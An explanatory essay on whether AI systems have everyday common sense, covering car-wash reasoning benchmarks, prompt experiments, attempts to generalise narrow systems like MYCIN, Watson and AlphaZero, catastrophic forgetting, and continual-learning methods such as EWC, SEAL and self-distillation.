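The human score is probably too high, because the researchers used the same ratings to select the questions. DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over the raters is too small to be meaningful. Opus 4.6 scores slightly below them, but its margin of error (0.74 to 0.89) includes their score. On short questions like these, the best models seem to have about as much common sense as careful people. GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout clearly have less.

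Selectivity also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, though one is often worse than the other. Somebody who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but somebody who walks to have a car washed has to go home to fetch the car. Opus 4.6's kind of mistake is the less serious one in this example. It could do more harm elsewhere, for instance if a model sends someone to an expensive specialist for a job that a cheap shop nearby can do.

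Constraints like the one at the car wash, where an object has to be at the destination, were still the hardest. Across the ten models, p_A averaged 0.73 for these and at least 0.92 for every other kind, such as a shop being closed or not offering a service. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average.

Some frontier models have solved the car-wash problem, although Li and colleagues conclude that frontier models haven't. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right about every constraint of this kind in CORE-100, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 were right 96% of the time. The best models may be less reliable when they answer in their own words. In another test by the same researchers, where models could do this, Opus 4.6 was right on 81% of questions about such constraints. The two scores aren't strictly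 comparable, because that test used different questions and a language model graded the answers.

### How much does the distance matter?

Someone who knows that the car has to be at the car wash will drive there whether it is ten metres away or ten kilometres. Li and colleagues checked whether models do the same by changing the distance in the question from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open-weight models, because anyone who runs such a model can read the exact probability it gives to each answer. From these they calculated

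s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

which is positive if the model favours walking. They did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

If the hidden constraint decided the answer, s would be negative for the car wash at every distance. Instead, the preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way on both kinds of trip. The constraint only moved the whole curve down by a roughly constant amount δ:

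s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ, where δ is negative

The difference between these two models shows why this matters:

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| s for a coffee shop 10 m away | 8.4 | 0.9 |
| s for a car wash 10 m away | 4.9 | −2.1 |
| Average shift δ | −2.9 | −2.5 |
| Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving for coffee | 5 km | 500 m |
| Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving to the car wash | 2 km | 10 m |

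An s of 4.9 means that the model gives "walk" about 130 times the probability of "drive". At 100 metres, GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models that preferred driving to the car wash over walking. It was right because it had little preference for walking to begin with, and the constraint changed Qwen3-32B's answers slightly more than it changed GPT-OSS-120B's. Someone using an ordinary test would still conclude that GPT-OSS-120B understood the problem.

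In these experiments, the researchers read the probabilities straight after the question, before the models could reason in writing. The curves therefore show a model's initial tendency, which reasoning might correct. The way of asking matters. In Wunderlich's test, GPT-OSS-120B was right only once in ten runs. Reading probabilities also excludes the strongest models, because their developers provide only text, not the exact probabilities.

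A larger set of questions gives some support to this idea. Fourteen models answered 19 questions, each in three versions. They were right 70% of the time when the misleading detail was strong, 76% when it was moderate and 84% when it was weak. For example, a car wash two miles away has the same hidden constraint as one across the road, but models take it into account more often.

### Can a better prompt fix it?

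Models that fail the car-wash question usually have the knowledge they need. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, and it recommended walking every time. But when Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model corrected itself 19 times out of 20.

The follow-up question reveals the answer, so Jo looked for general instructions that would help. When the instructions described the user's car and said it was parked in the driveway, the model was right 30% of the time. Asking it to write down the situation, the task, the action and the result, in that order, raised its score to 85%. In all 17 correct answers, the model had described the task as being about the car, and in the three wrong ones, as being about the person. Adding more background information raised the score to 100%. Wunderlich recommends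 giving models more context, but here that helped much less than making the model state the goal.

The improvement disappeared in a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, gave the same ten lines of instructions to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and it was right 100 times out of 100. Jo then put the instructions inside a job-interview coaching app's prompt, which has more than 60 lines. With one user profile the model was never right in 20 attempts, and with another it was right six times.

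Jo's explanation is that the long prompt also told the model to lead with specifics, which made it answer before it had reasoned. In a separate trial, a reply first recommended walking, then worked out that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. Jo's explanation is plausible, but the long prompt also cast the model as a job candidate, and Jo didn't separately test the effect of answering before reasoning. Jo also didn't try Sonnet 4.6 without any instructions, so the 100% may be partly due to the newer model.

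Jo also never tested a question about a gift card, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every errand would have scored 100% too. Li and colleagues tested three other prompts on four models, using both versions of their questions. One prompt was to think step by step, another was to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and the third was to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and model reliably increased selectivity, and only by 0.04.

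Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its p_A barely changed, but its p_R rose by about 0.05, so its selectivity fell by 0.04. A fourth prompt asked the model to imagine that the most important object or place in the question was unavailable. DeepSeek R1 then behaved as if far more errands had a hidden constraint, perhaps nearly all of them, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53.

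These results don't contradict Jo's. The four models already took most of the constraints in CORE-100 into account, which left little room to improve, while Sonnet 4.5 started at zero on the car-wash question. A prompt that makes the model state its goal may well help with a question it otherwise always gets wrong. But the car-wash question alone isn't enough to tell whether the model now takes the constraint into account or only answers more cautiously.

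Graders can also make this mistake. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade answers to both versions, and at first included the hidden constraint in its instructions. It then marked as wrong 95 of 96 correct answers to the version without the constraint. When its instructions contained only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, it made no mistakes.

### Newer models and real work

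CORE-100's results are from July 2026 and don't include Claude Fable 5, which already led SimpleBench by then, or GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, its own model, on everyday tasks such as planning meals for a parent just diagnosed with diabetes. About 100 users wrote the tasks and the criteria for a good result. HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark* gives GPT-6 Astra's overall score as 80%, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2, from December 2025. This is fast progress, though OpenAI designed the test and reported the scores itself.

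Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* describes a test of 544 simple prompts that measures whether models get everyday questions right every time, even when the wording varies slightly. Google reports significant progress over six months, but is inviting the public to send in everyday questions that models still get wrong. Models remain much weaker at judging what they see. On everyday questions about pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and people scored 93.1%, according to *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), a Russian news report.

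A lapse like the car-wash answer does little harm as long as a person reads the advice before acting on it. The woman with the dirty car will notice the mistake by the time she arrives at the car wash without her car. A similar lapse could do more harm when a model works through a long task alone and each step depends on the ones before.

The evidence from such work is indirect. AA-Briefcase, a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives models office projects that would take weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat messages and meeting transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the best model, Claude Fable 5, met all the criteria on only 3% of the tasks. This standard is severe. If each task had 20 independent criteria, a model that met each one 84% of the time would meet all 20 on only about 3% of tasks.

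The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the 3%. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could have found only by combining several sources. Because those details were in the files, the benchmark doesn't test whether a model can supply common knowledge that people leave unstated. But missing them is a similar mistake to recommending walking to the car wash, and a manager may find it harder to spot in a finished report.

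## Can a narrow system be made general by teaching it afterwards?

Language models learned something about almost everything before anyone applied them to specific tasks. Developers could also work in the opposite order, perfecting one narrow system after another and only then adding the everyday knowledge that connects them.

There is a reasonable case for making a narrow system general by teaching it afterwards. Narrow systems already beat every human player at chess, and a developer can measure how good each system is and improve it without affecting the others. The missing part can look small by comparison. In the car-wash example, one program could contain the route, another the price of fuel and a third the steps for cleaning a car, and all they would lack is the fact that the car has to come along.

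### For and against

The best defence is *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026), in which the philosopher Daniel Kilov answers David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell. They think that intelligence means solving many problems with a few ideas, and that a vast collection of specialised calculators wouldn't have it. Kilov replies that human experts are much like such collections. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a picture book. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players find it harder than less expert ones to adapt to arbitrary new rules. Kilov argues that if these people count as intelligent, so should an "archipelago of experts", a machine made of millions of specialised modules with no unifying principles.

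This is good evidence that expertise in one area doesn't spread to others by itself. But a radiologist who can't find Waldo still knows that she has to take her car to the car wash, and she knew such things long before she studied radiology. Human experts acquire general knowledge before they specialize, so they are a better argument for teaching everyday knowledge first.

One of Kilov's examples also suggests that connecting specialists is harder than it seems. In 1980, Gick and Holyoak asked people how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The answer is to aim many weak rays at it from different directions. The participants had read about a general who captured a fortress by splitting his army into small groups that arrived by different roads. When the story was part of a memory task and nobody mentioned it might help, only 3 out of 15 found the answer. When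 participants were told to use the story, all of them found the answer in one experiment, and 76% found at least part of it in another. Those who missed it without the hint had the knowledge but didn't notice it applied, much like the model that recommended walking until somebody asked how the car would get washed.

*AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for an essay prize, predicts that a thousand narrow networks will beat a single AGI at any real business or military objective, given equal data and computing power. That may well be true if somebody has already set the objective and divided up the work, but that person has then supplied much of the common sense.

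Charles Simon, who runs the company FutureAI, thinks the order is wrong. In *Is AI Advancing Too Quickly?*, Simon (2023) argues that nobody can create an adult's common sense without first creating a child's, and that the hope that superhuman narrow skills would merge into common sense "hasn't borne fruit". In an article about GPT-3, he says developers skip the child's stage because a three-year-old's abilities aren't useful or marketable. Simon has a stake in this, since he develops software for a rival approach. His claim about narrow skills has held up better than his claim that a child's stage must come first, which seems to be wrong, since the best language models had no such stage and now do about as well as careful people on short questions about hidden constraints.

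In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) objects to treating every narrow success as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, a term he took from Bar-Hillel, McCarthy's critic at Teddington. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

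To show that the proposal works, somebody would have to take a real specialist system, teach it everyday knowledge, and check that it still does its old job as well as before. It should then succeed at tasks that need both kinds of knowledge and that both the original specialist and a generalist without the specialty fail. This approach should also take fewer resources than starting with a general system, or there would be little reason to work in this order.

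### MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program from the 1970s, advised doctors on antibiotics by applying several hundred if-then rules. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged its prescriptions alongside those of nine human prescribers, without knowing that one of the ten was a program. They accepted 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions, compared with an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student. The best Stanford specialist was only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN, so the test doesn't show that the program was better than all five, but it clearly performed at an expert level.

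MYCIN's developers had already extended it once, from blood infections to meningitis, by adding rules. Everyday knowledge would have been much harder to add. McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, pointed out that the program could represent bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not doctors, hospitals, illness or death. Even patients were missing in a sense, because MYCIN asked many questions about the current patient but had no way to compare two patients.

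In McCarthy's example, MYCIN would recommend only two weeks of tetracycline for a patient with cholera. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then. A programmer could fix this one case by adding a rule to replace the lost fluids. To work out the treatment by itself, MYCIN would need to represent that the patient keeps losing fluid while the drug takes effect, and that this can be fatal. It had no concept of a patient whose condition changes over time, so a programmer would have to rebuild it around that concept and revise many of the existing rules.

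McCarthy admitted that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as the doctor using it had some. When its developers wanted something more general, they removed the medical rules. The remaining program, EMYCIN, could run on other sets of rules, and people used it to build new specialized systems, including one for lung disease.

### Watson goes to medical school

IBM's Watson is the best-known narrow system that anyone has tried to retrain. Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010) report that about 20 researchers spent three years bringing it to expert level at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson beat two of the best human players in 2011. IBM then wanted it to advise doctors. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Watson Goes to Med School* describes the plan at the Memorial Sloan-Kettering Cancer Center in New York, where the oncologist Mark Kris looked forward to having a fully trained assistant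 by late 2013.

Slides published by NIST, the US standards institute, and written by somebody who helped to train Watson, list three kinds of adaptation:

- Content. Watson received medical textbooks, guidelines and journal articles to search.
- Training. It practised on questions with known answers, from a collection of 5,000 written for a doctors' quiz, to learn how much weight to give each of its components.
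- Function. Programmers wrote new components for analysing medical questions and evidence.

Only the first two resemble teaching. The third fits the description of narrow AI in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) as a system that people typically have to reprogram when its context changes even a little.

Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017), in *WatsonPaths*, measured how much Watson had learned with 500 multiple-choice questions for medical students, each describing a patient. They compared it with a simple program that counted how often each answer appeared in relevant passages, and with WatsonPaths, a new system that split each case into smaller questions for Watson and combined the answers:

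| | All 500 questions | 156 diagnosis questions |
|---|---|---|
| Counting words in passages | 30.6% | 41.0% |
| Watson, adapted to medicine | 42.0% | 53.8% |
| WatsonPaths | 48.0% | 64.1% |

Guessing would score about 20%. Watson's skill at answering quiz questions therefore helped in medicine, but not very much. One weakness was that it treated every phrase in a question as potentially important, so irrelevant details about a patient could weaken the case for the right answer. This is the problem of relevance that Bar-Hillel had raised with McCarthy.

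Real patients' records were harder to interpret than exam questions. According to the slides from NIST, doctors used inconsistent abbreviations, copied notes from one another, and added problems to a patient's list but rarely deleted them. A human reader would assume that a sprained ankle from ten years ago has healed, but a program needs information about how long sprains take to heal to reach the same conclusion.

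Watson for Oncology, which IBM sold to hospitals, avoided some of these difficulties by relying on people. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* reports that the product's recommendations came entirely from human overseers, who told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. IBM's executives said that it was improving rapidly and saved doctors time. But according to BigDATAwire (2021), a cancer clinic that spent a reported $62 million developing a system with IBM had yet to see the promised impact. Kris explained that what a doctor takes from an article may not be the study's main point. Language Log's *Ouch* quotes IEEE Spectrum's 2019 verdict that IBM had overpromised and underdelivered.

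Watson's failure is weaker evidence against the proposal than it looks, because IBM taught it a second specialty and nobody seriously tried to teach it what everyone knows. Its difficulties with relevance and old records suggest, though, that the second specialty needed such knowledge.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

DeepMind's game-playing programs became more general in a different way. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after training on thousands of human games. A year later, AlphaZero was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. Within hours it was better than the strongest chess and shogi programs of the time. MuZero, from 2019, wasn't given the rules. It learned a world model that predicted only what it needed to choose a move, and it matched AlphaZero at the board games and learned 57 Atari video games.

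If Anyone Builds It's *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?* counts AlphaZero among the insights that moved the field forward, because a single algorithm could master several games. But DeepMind used it to train a separate network for each game, and the network that played Go could not play chess. An interviewee in Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel* points out that such models "can't go and learn English".

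Part of the reason is how the networks are built. AlphaZero's Go network gives a probability to each of 362 moves, one for every point on the board and one for passing. Its chess network does the same for 4,672 moves. None of these outputs means "drive", so neither network can answer the car-wash question, however much anyone teaches it about cars.

As with MYCIN and EMYCIN, only the method of building specialist systems became general. That method is still limited because it needs a clear score and millions of practice attempts. Games provide both, but a person doesn't get millions of attempts at washing a car, and most everyday tasks have no agreed score.

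### What happens to the old skill

Someone could add the missing outputs and continue training, but the new training changes the same weights that produce the old skill. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) studied this problem and proposed a remedy in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*.

Even a network with only two weights, a and b, can lose an old task by learning a new one. The network multiplies its first input by a and its second by b, and adds the results. In the old task, the inputs are 1 and 0 and the right answer is 1. After training on this task, a is 1 and b is 0. In the new task, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the right answer is 3, so a and b have to add up to 3. Plain training changes both weights equally, since both affect the error equally, and ends with a at 2 and b at 1. The network now gets the new task right, but it answers 2 instead of 1 on the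 old task.

Leaving a alone and changing only b would have solved both tasks. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) encourages the network to do this. While the network learns task B, EWC minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

where L_B is the ordinary loss on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, θ*ᵢ is its value after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance to the old task, that is, how sharply the old error rises when the weight changes. The penalty works like a spring that pulls each weight back to where it was, with stiffer springs on the important weights. In the example, F is 1 for a and 0 for b, because the old task's second input is always 0. The same example also shows why equally stiff springs don't work (here the loss is half the squared error, and λ is 2 for the equal springs):

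| | a | b | Old task (should be 1) | New task (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new task | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Plain training | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Equal springs | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| EWC | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Kirkpatrick and his coauthors found the same pattern in real networks. They made several tasks from one set of handwritten digits by shuffling the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. With plain training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. With equal springs, it remembered more of the first but couldn't learn the second properly. EWC let it learn many of these tasks in sequence with only a modest increase in errors.

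They then trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn. An agent that played all ten at human level or better would score 10. With plain training the total stayed below 1, because learning each new game erased what the agent had learned about the last one. Agents with EWC learned to play several. These agents also had a component for recognising which game they were playing and a small number of weights reserved for each game. Agents need some help of this kind when tasks conflict. If the old and new tasks in the small example had the same inputs but different right answers, no values of a and b could satisfy both.

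Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated part of the work in a paper with the same title. They confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but makes networks slightly worse at learning new tasks. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) describes EWC as promising but its wider usefulness as unresolved.

Remembering every task wouldn't be enough to make a narrow system general. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that the less alike two tasks were, the more their network used separate weights for them in its early layers, although it still shared weights near the output. A network might therefore keep its ability to play chess while learning about cars, without ever using one to help with the other.

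### One network for many tasks

The simplest way to avoid forgetting is to train on all the tasks at once. In 2022, Scott Reed and colleagues at DeepMind did this with Gato, a network of about 1.2 billion parameters that could play Atari games, caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. It could produce outputs for all these tasks because it turned words, button presses and joint movements into a single sequence of tokens and predicted the next token.

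Gato is the closest of these cases to the proposal, since most of its examples of games and other control tasks came from specialist agents that had already mastered them. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 tasks, so one network can learn the skills of many specialists, if somewhat imperfectly. But it had trained on all of these tasks. When the researchers gave it a few demonstrations of tasks they had held back from training, its earlier training often helped, though not with the Atari game Boxing. They suspected that the game's images looked too different from its training data.

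Robots give stronger evidence of transfer, and it favours the reverse order. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 started from models that had learned from pictures and text on the web, and learned to write out a robot arm's movements as strings of numbers. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and surroundings, it succeeded about 62% of the time, compared with 32% for RT-1, an earlier model without this pretraining. The researchers also tested how much each part of the training contributed to success in unfamiliar situations:

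| Training | 5 billion parameters | 55 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Robot data only, from random weights | 9% | not tested |
| Web pretraining, then robot data | 42% | 52% |
| Web pretraining, then robot and web data mixed | 44% | 63% |

Most of the smaller model's ability to handle new situations came from what it had learned before it controlled a robot. The larger model also did better when it kept training on web data, probably because it forgot less. RT-2 used the movements in its robot data for new purposes, such as choosing a rock when asked for something that could serve as a hammer, but it didn't learn new movements from the web.

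In 2025, Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model by having it control robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training showed mobile robots doing housework. The rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web, so a model trained only on housework would have had far less to learn from. After training on data from about a hundred places, π0.5 did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had also been trained there. These results come from the company's own tests, and the robot still made mistakes. Google's Gemini Robotics, released the same year, is also built on a general model, and Google reported that it more than doubled the scores of competing systems on a test of generalisation.

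### A generalist with specialist tools

Starting with a general model doesn't solve everything. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (2025) proposes adding a layer above a pretrained language model that ties the model's knowledge to the constraints of the problem, checks the reasoning, and decides when to answer, revise or refuse. On this view, many failures blamed on the model are failures of coordination. The car-wash results partly fit this view, but telling models to list the conditions for reaching a goal barely helped, so the layer would have to do more than prompt for such a list.

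The language model can also use specialized tools for some of the work. In 2023, Timo Schick and colleagues at Meta trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools while writing. On one set of arithmetic word problems it scored 40.4%, compared with 14.8% when the researchers switched the tools off and 14.0% for GPT-3, which is about 26 times as large. The language model still had to work out from the story which numbers to add, and the calculator became no more general.

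Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, think AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is an AGI on its own. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report, has a second find the news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse the trends, and then writes the summary. They think cost will favour this arrangement because a cheap specialist is good enough for most jobs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise compares specialised language models to a team of human specialists, which can outperform a single generalist on a complex project. The comparison suits language models better than it suits programs like MYCIN, because human specialists have common sense before they specialise.

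Tomašev and colleagues suggest recognising a patchwork AGI by whether the group routinely solves tasks that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range of fields. The test would have to be stricter for the narrow-first proposal, because if a language model divides up the work, the group's common sense may come from a system that was general from the start. Replacing the language model with a program that only passes messages would show whether the specialists could solve the tasks without it.

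People can also belong to such a group. With MYCIN, the doctor supplied the common sense and used the program as a tool. Tomašev and his coauthors consider the reverse, in which the agents set the objectives and hire people for narrow jobs, such as manual work.

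## Can a system go on learning after it is put to work?

Human specialists keep learning after they start work. A new bookkeeper who already knows accounting still spends months learning which customers pay late and how her boss likes the figures set out. Most language models keep the weights they had when training ended. They can use what a user tells them, but the next user starts with the same model.

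### Sutskever's fifteen-year-old

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence (SSI), wants to build a system that learns as the bookkeeper does. He described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever thinks the term AGI has misled people, because it suggests a machine that already knows how to do everything, which no person does. His system would leave the laboratory like a very able fifteen-year-old who is eager to learn but doesn't know much yet. It would then be put to work as a programmer or a doctor, and that work would include a period of trial and error.

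Patel said that many copies of a system could learn different jobs at the same time and then merge what they had learned, which people can't do with their minds. He argued that the merged system would in effect be superintelligent, even if it never improved its own software. Sutskever thought rapid economic growth was likely but couldn't say how rapid. He also expected companies to specialise, because if one had used a great deal of computing power to get good at litigation, others might not want to use as much to catch up. Patel objected that a single company could have a copy learn every job, and Sutskever called this a valid argument.

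All of this requires a learner that generalises much better than today's models. Sutskever points out that a fifteen-year-old has taken in a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows far less, but wouldn't make the mistakes models make. He compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He expects that another student, who practises for 100 hours and also does very well, will probably have the better career.

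Evolution might explain some of the difference. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but driving depends on eyesight, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts this explanation for seeing, hearing and moving, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that if people still learn these reliably from little data, they must have a better general way of learning.

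The inference is weaker for mathematics than for programming, at least if Spelke is right that children are born with core knowledge of number and place. Programming also draws on older abilities, such as language and planning. So people may well have a better way of learning, but inborn knowledge could still explain part of their success.

Sutskever thinks people also benefit from a value function, a sense of how well things are going before the result is known. A chess player who loses a piece can tell at once that she has made a mistake. In reinforcement learning on a long task, the system usually learns nothing until it has finished a solution and received a score. But Sutskever says a system could learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly, so he must think something else is missing.

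When Patel asked how training would have to change, Sutskever said that he had many opinions but that not all ideas in machine learning are discussed freely. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He thinks such a system is possible because people already learn that well. This is a good reason, but it doesn't show how long the search will take. Sutskever says that nobody knows how to build such a system yet, and that it could be harder than he expects if human neurons do more computing than people think. Nobody outside SSI can check his range without a description of the steps. He also has a stake in the estimate, since SSI had raised $3 billion to work on the ideas he wouldn't discuss.

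### Experience and the saxophone

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue that developers are running out of good human data and that imitating people can't take a system beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn from a continuous stream of experience lasting months or years. The rewards would come from measurable consequences in the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness agent, for example, might receive rewards based on its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how much each of these counted. This would give a machine the experience outside education that Turing thought helped form an adult mind but left out of his plan for a learning machine.

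Their example of what experience can add is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and then generated 100 million more by trial and error. A program could check each proof. The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that today's reasoning models can automate a field only if they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. A fitness agent gets much less exact feedback. Its user may sleep badly because of a new exercise plan or a noisy neighbour, and the agent would need weeks of data to tell which.

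Patel had made his own case in June 2025, in the essay *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He had spent about 100 hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast, for instance by rewriting transcripts. He found them passable at such tasks but couldn't get them to improve as an employee would. In his view, people are useful at work mainly because they build up context, examine their failures and pick up small improvements.

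He asks his readers to imagine teaching the saxophone the way people have to teach a language model. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next student, who has never held a saxophone either. No student will play well just from reading the instructions, however good they become.

The comparison works for skills that are hard to put into words, but less well for facts about a job, such as which customers pay late, because a new employee can learn these from a note almost as well as from experience.

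### Three places to keep a lesson

Suppose an assistant takes bookings for a car wash, and the manager tells it that vans over 2.1 metres won't fit. There are three places where it could keep this lesson:

- **In its current input.** The manager's message stays in the conversation, and the model takes it into account in each word it writes. This is in-context learning. The weights stay the same, so the lesson is gone when the conversation ends or grows too long for the model's input.
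- **In notes outside the model.** The assistant writes "no vans over 2.1 m" in a file. When the next customer calls, the software around the model puts the file, or the parts that seem relevant, into the model's input. The lesson then works through in-context learning again. It fails if the assistant never wrote the note, wrote it badly, or can't find it when a customer mentions a van.
- **In its weights.** A training program adjusts the weights until the model turns tall vans away without any reminder. The lesson then takes up no room in the input. But training may cause catastrophic forgetting, and a wrong lesson is harder to find and delete than a line in a file.

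Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks a model may be able to learn much of what it needs from its input. He told Patel in February 2026 that a million tokens of input would take a person days or weeks to read, and that models do learn from it. He regarded longer inputs as an engineering problem and thought continual learning might turn out not to be a barrier. In programming, for example, a model can read a company's code at the start of each task, while a new employee needs months to learn it.

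A million tokens are about 670,000 words, at the ratio used in LeCun's calculation. Reading them at 250 words a minute would take 44 hours, or roughly one working week. An assistant that has been in a job for six months will therefore need to summarise most of what happened, and Patel doubts that summaries can keep what matters. When he worked with a coding assistant, it would often undo hard-won improvements to a program after summarising the conversation to save space, because the summary left out the reasons for them.

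Notes have one clear advantage for Patel's idea of merging what copies learn. If one copy of the booking assistant learns about tall vans and another learns that the car wash closes early on Sundays, somebody can put both notes in one file. Merging changes to weights is harder, even in the two-weight network from the example of forgetting, whose answer is a times the first input plus b times the second. This time both weights start at 0, and two copies learn separately:

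| Lessons | First copy | Second copy | Add the changes | Average the changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both learn that 1 and 1 should give 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 | gives 4, wrong | gives 2, right |
| One learns that 1 and 0 should give 2, the other that 0 and 1 should give 2 | a = 2, b = 0 | a = 0, b = 2 | gives 2 for each, right | gives 1 for each, wrong |

The changes to the weights are identical in both rows, so nobody could tell from the weights alone how to merge them. Developers could instead train one model on the collected experiences of all the copies, but they would have to avoid making the model forget.

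### Teaching the weights

The obvious way to put a document into a model's weights is to train the model on it, but this works surprisingly badly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a model write its own study notes first. Their method, SEAL, works like this:

1. The model reads a passage and writes notes on what follows from it.
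2. A program fine-tunes a copy of the model on the passage and these notes.
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The program repeats this with several sets of notes and keeps those that helped the copies most.
5. It trains the original model to write notes more like them.

With a model of 7 billion parameters, they compared several kinds of study material, one passage at a time:

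| Training material | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% |
| The passage and the model's notes, before SEAL training | 39.7% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% |
| The passage and the model's notes, after SEAL training | 47.0% |

Training the small model on the passage alone raised its score by less than one percentage point. After SEAL training, its own notes helped it about as much as notes written by GPT-4.1, a far larger model. With SEAL, an even smaller model learned to choose its own practice examples and training settings for visual puzzles. Its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%, but the test had only eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked ones they knew this kind of training could solve.

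SEAL did not solve forgetting. As the model learned one passage after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. SEAL also needs a quiz with known answers to test which notes are good. A booking assistant has no such quiz, although customer complaints might serve instead.

A method from January 2026 does better at keeping old abilities. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues use the fact that a model can often do something with an example in its input that it can't do without one. They make the model its own teacher. In the car-wash case, the demonstration might be a good reply to the owner of a tall van:

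1. The student, which sees only a customer's question, writes an answer.
2. The teacher is nearly the same model, but it sees both the question and the demonstration. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each word of the student's answer.
3. The training program changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The program minimises the average, over the student's own answers, of

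loss = Σ log [ p_student(word) / p_teacher(word) ]

If the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher, having seen the demonstration, gives it 0.2, that word adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the loss. Words they agree on add nothing. The student trains on its own sentences instead of someone else's, so training is less likely to change anything unrelated to the lesson.

A model of 7 billion parameters trained this way scored 70.2% on science questions, compared with 66.2% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Its average on tests of older abilities held steady at about 64.5%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that had happened after its training. On questions that required using these facts indirectly, such as which countries probably needed aid, it scored 98%, compared with 80% for ordinary fine-tuning.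 It also learned three skills in a row without losing the earlier ones.

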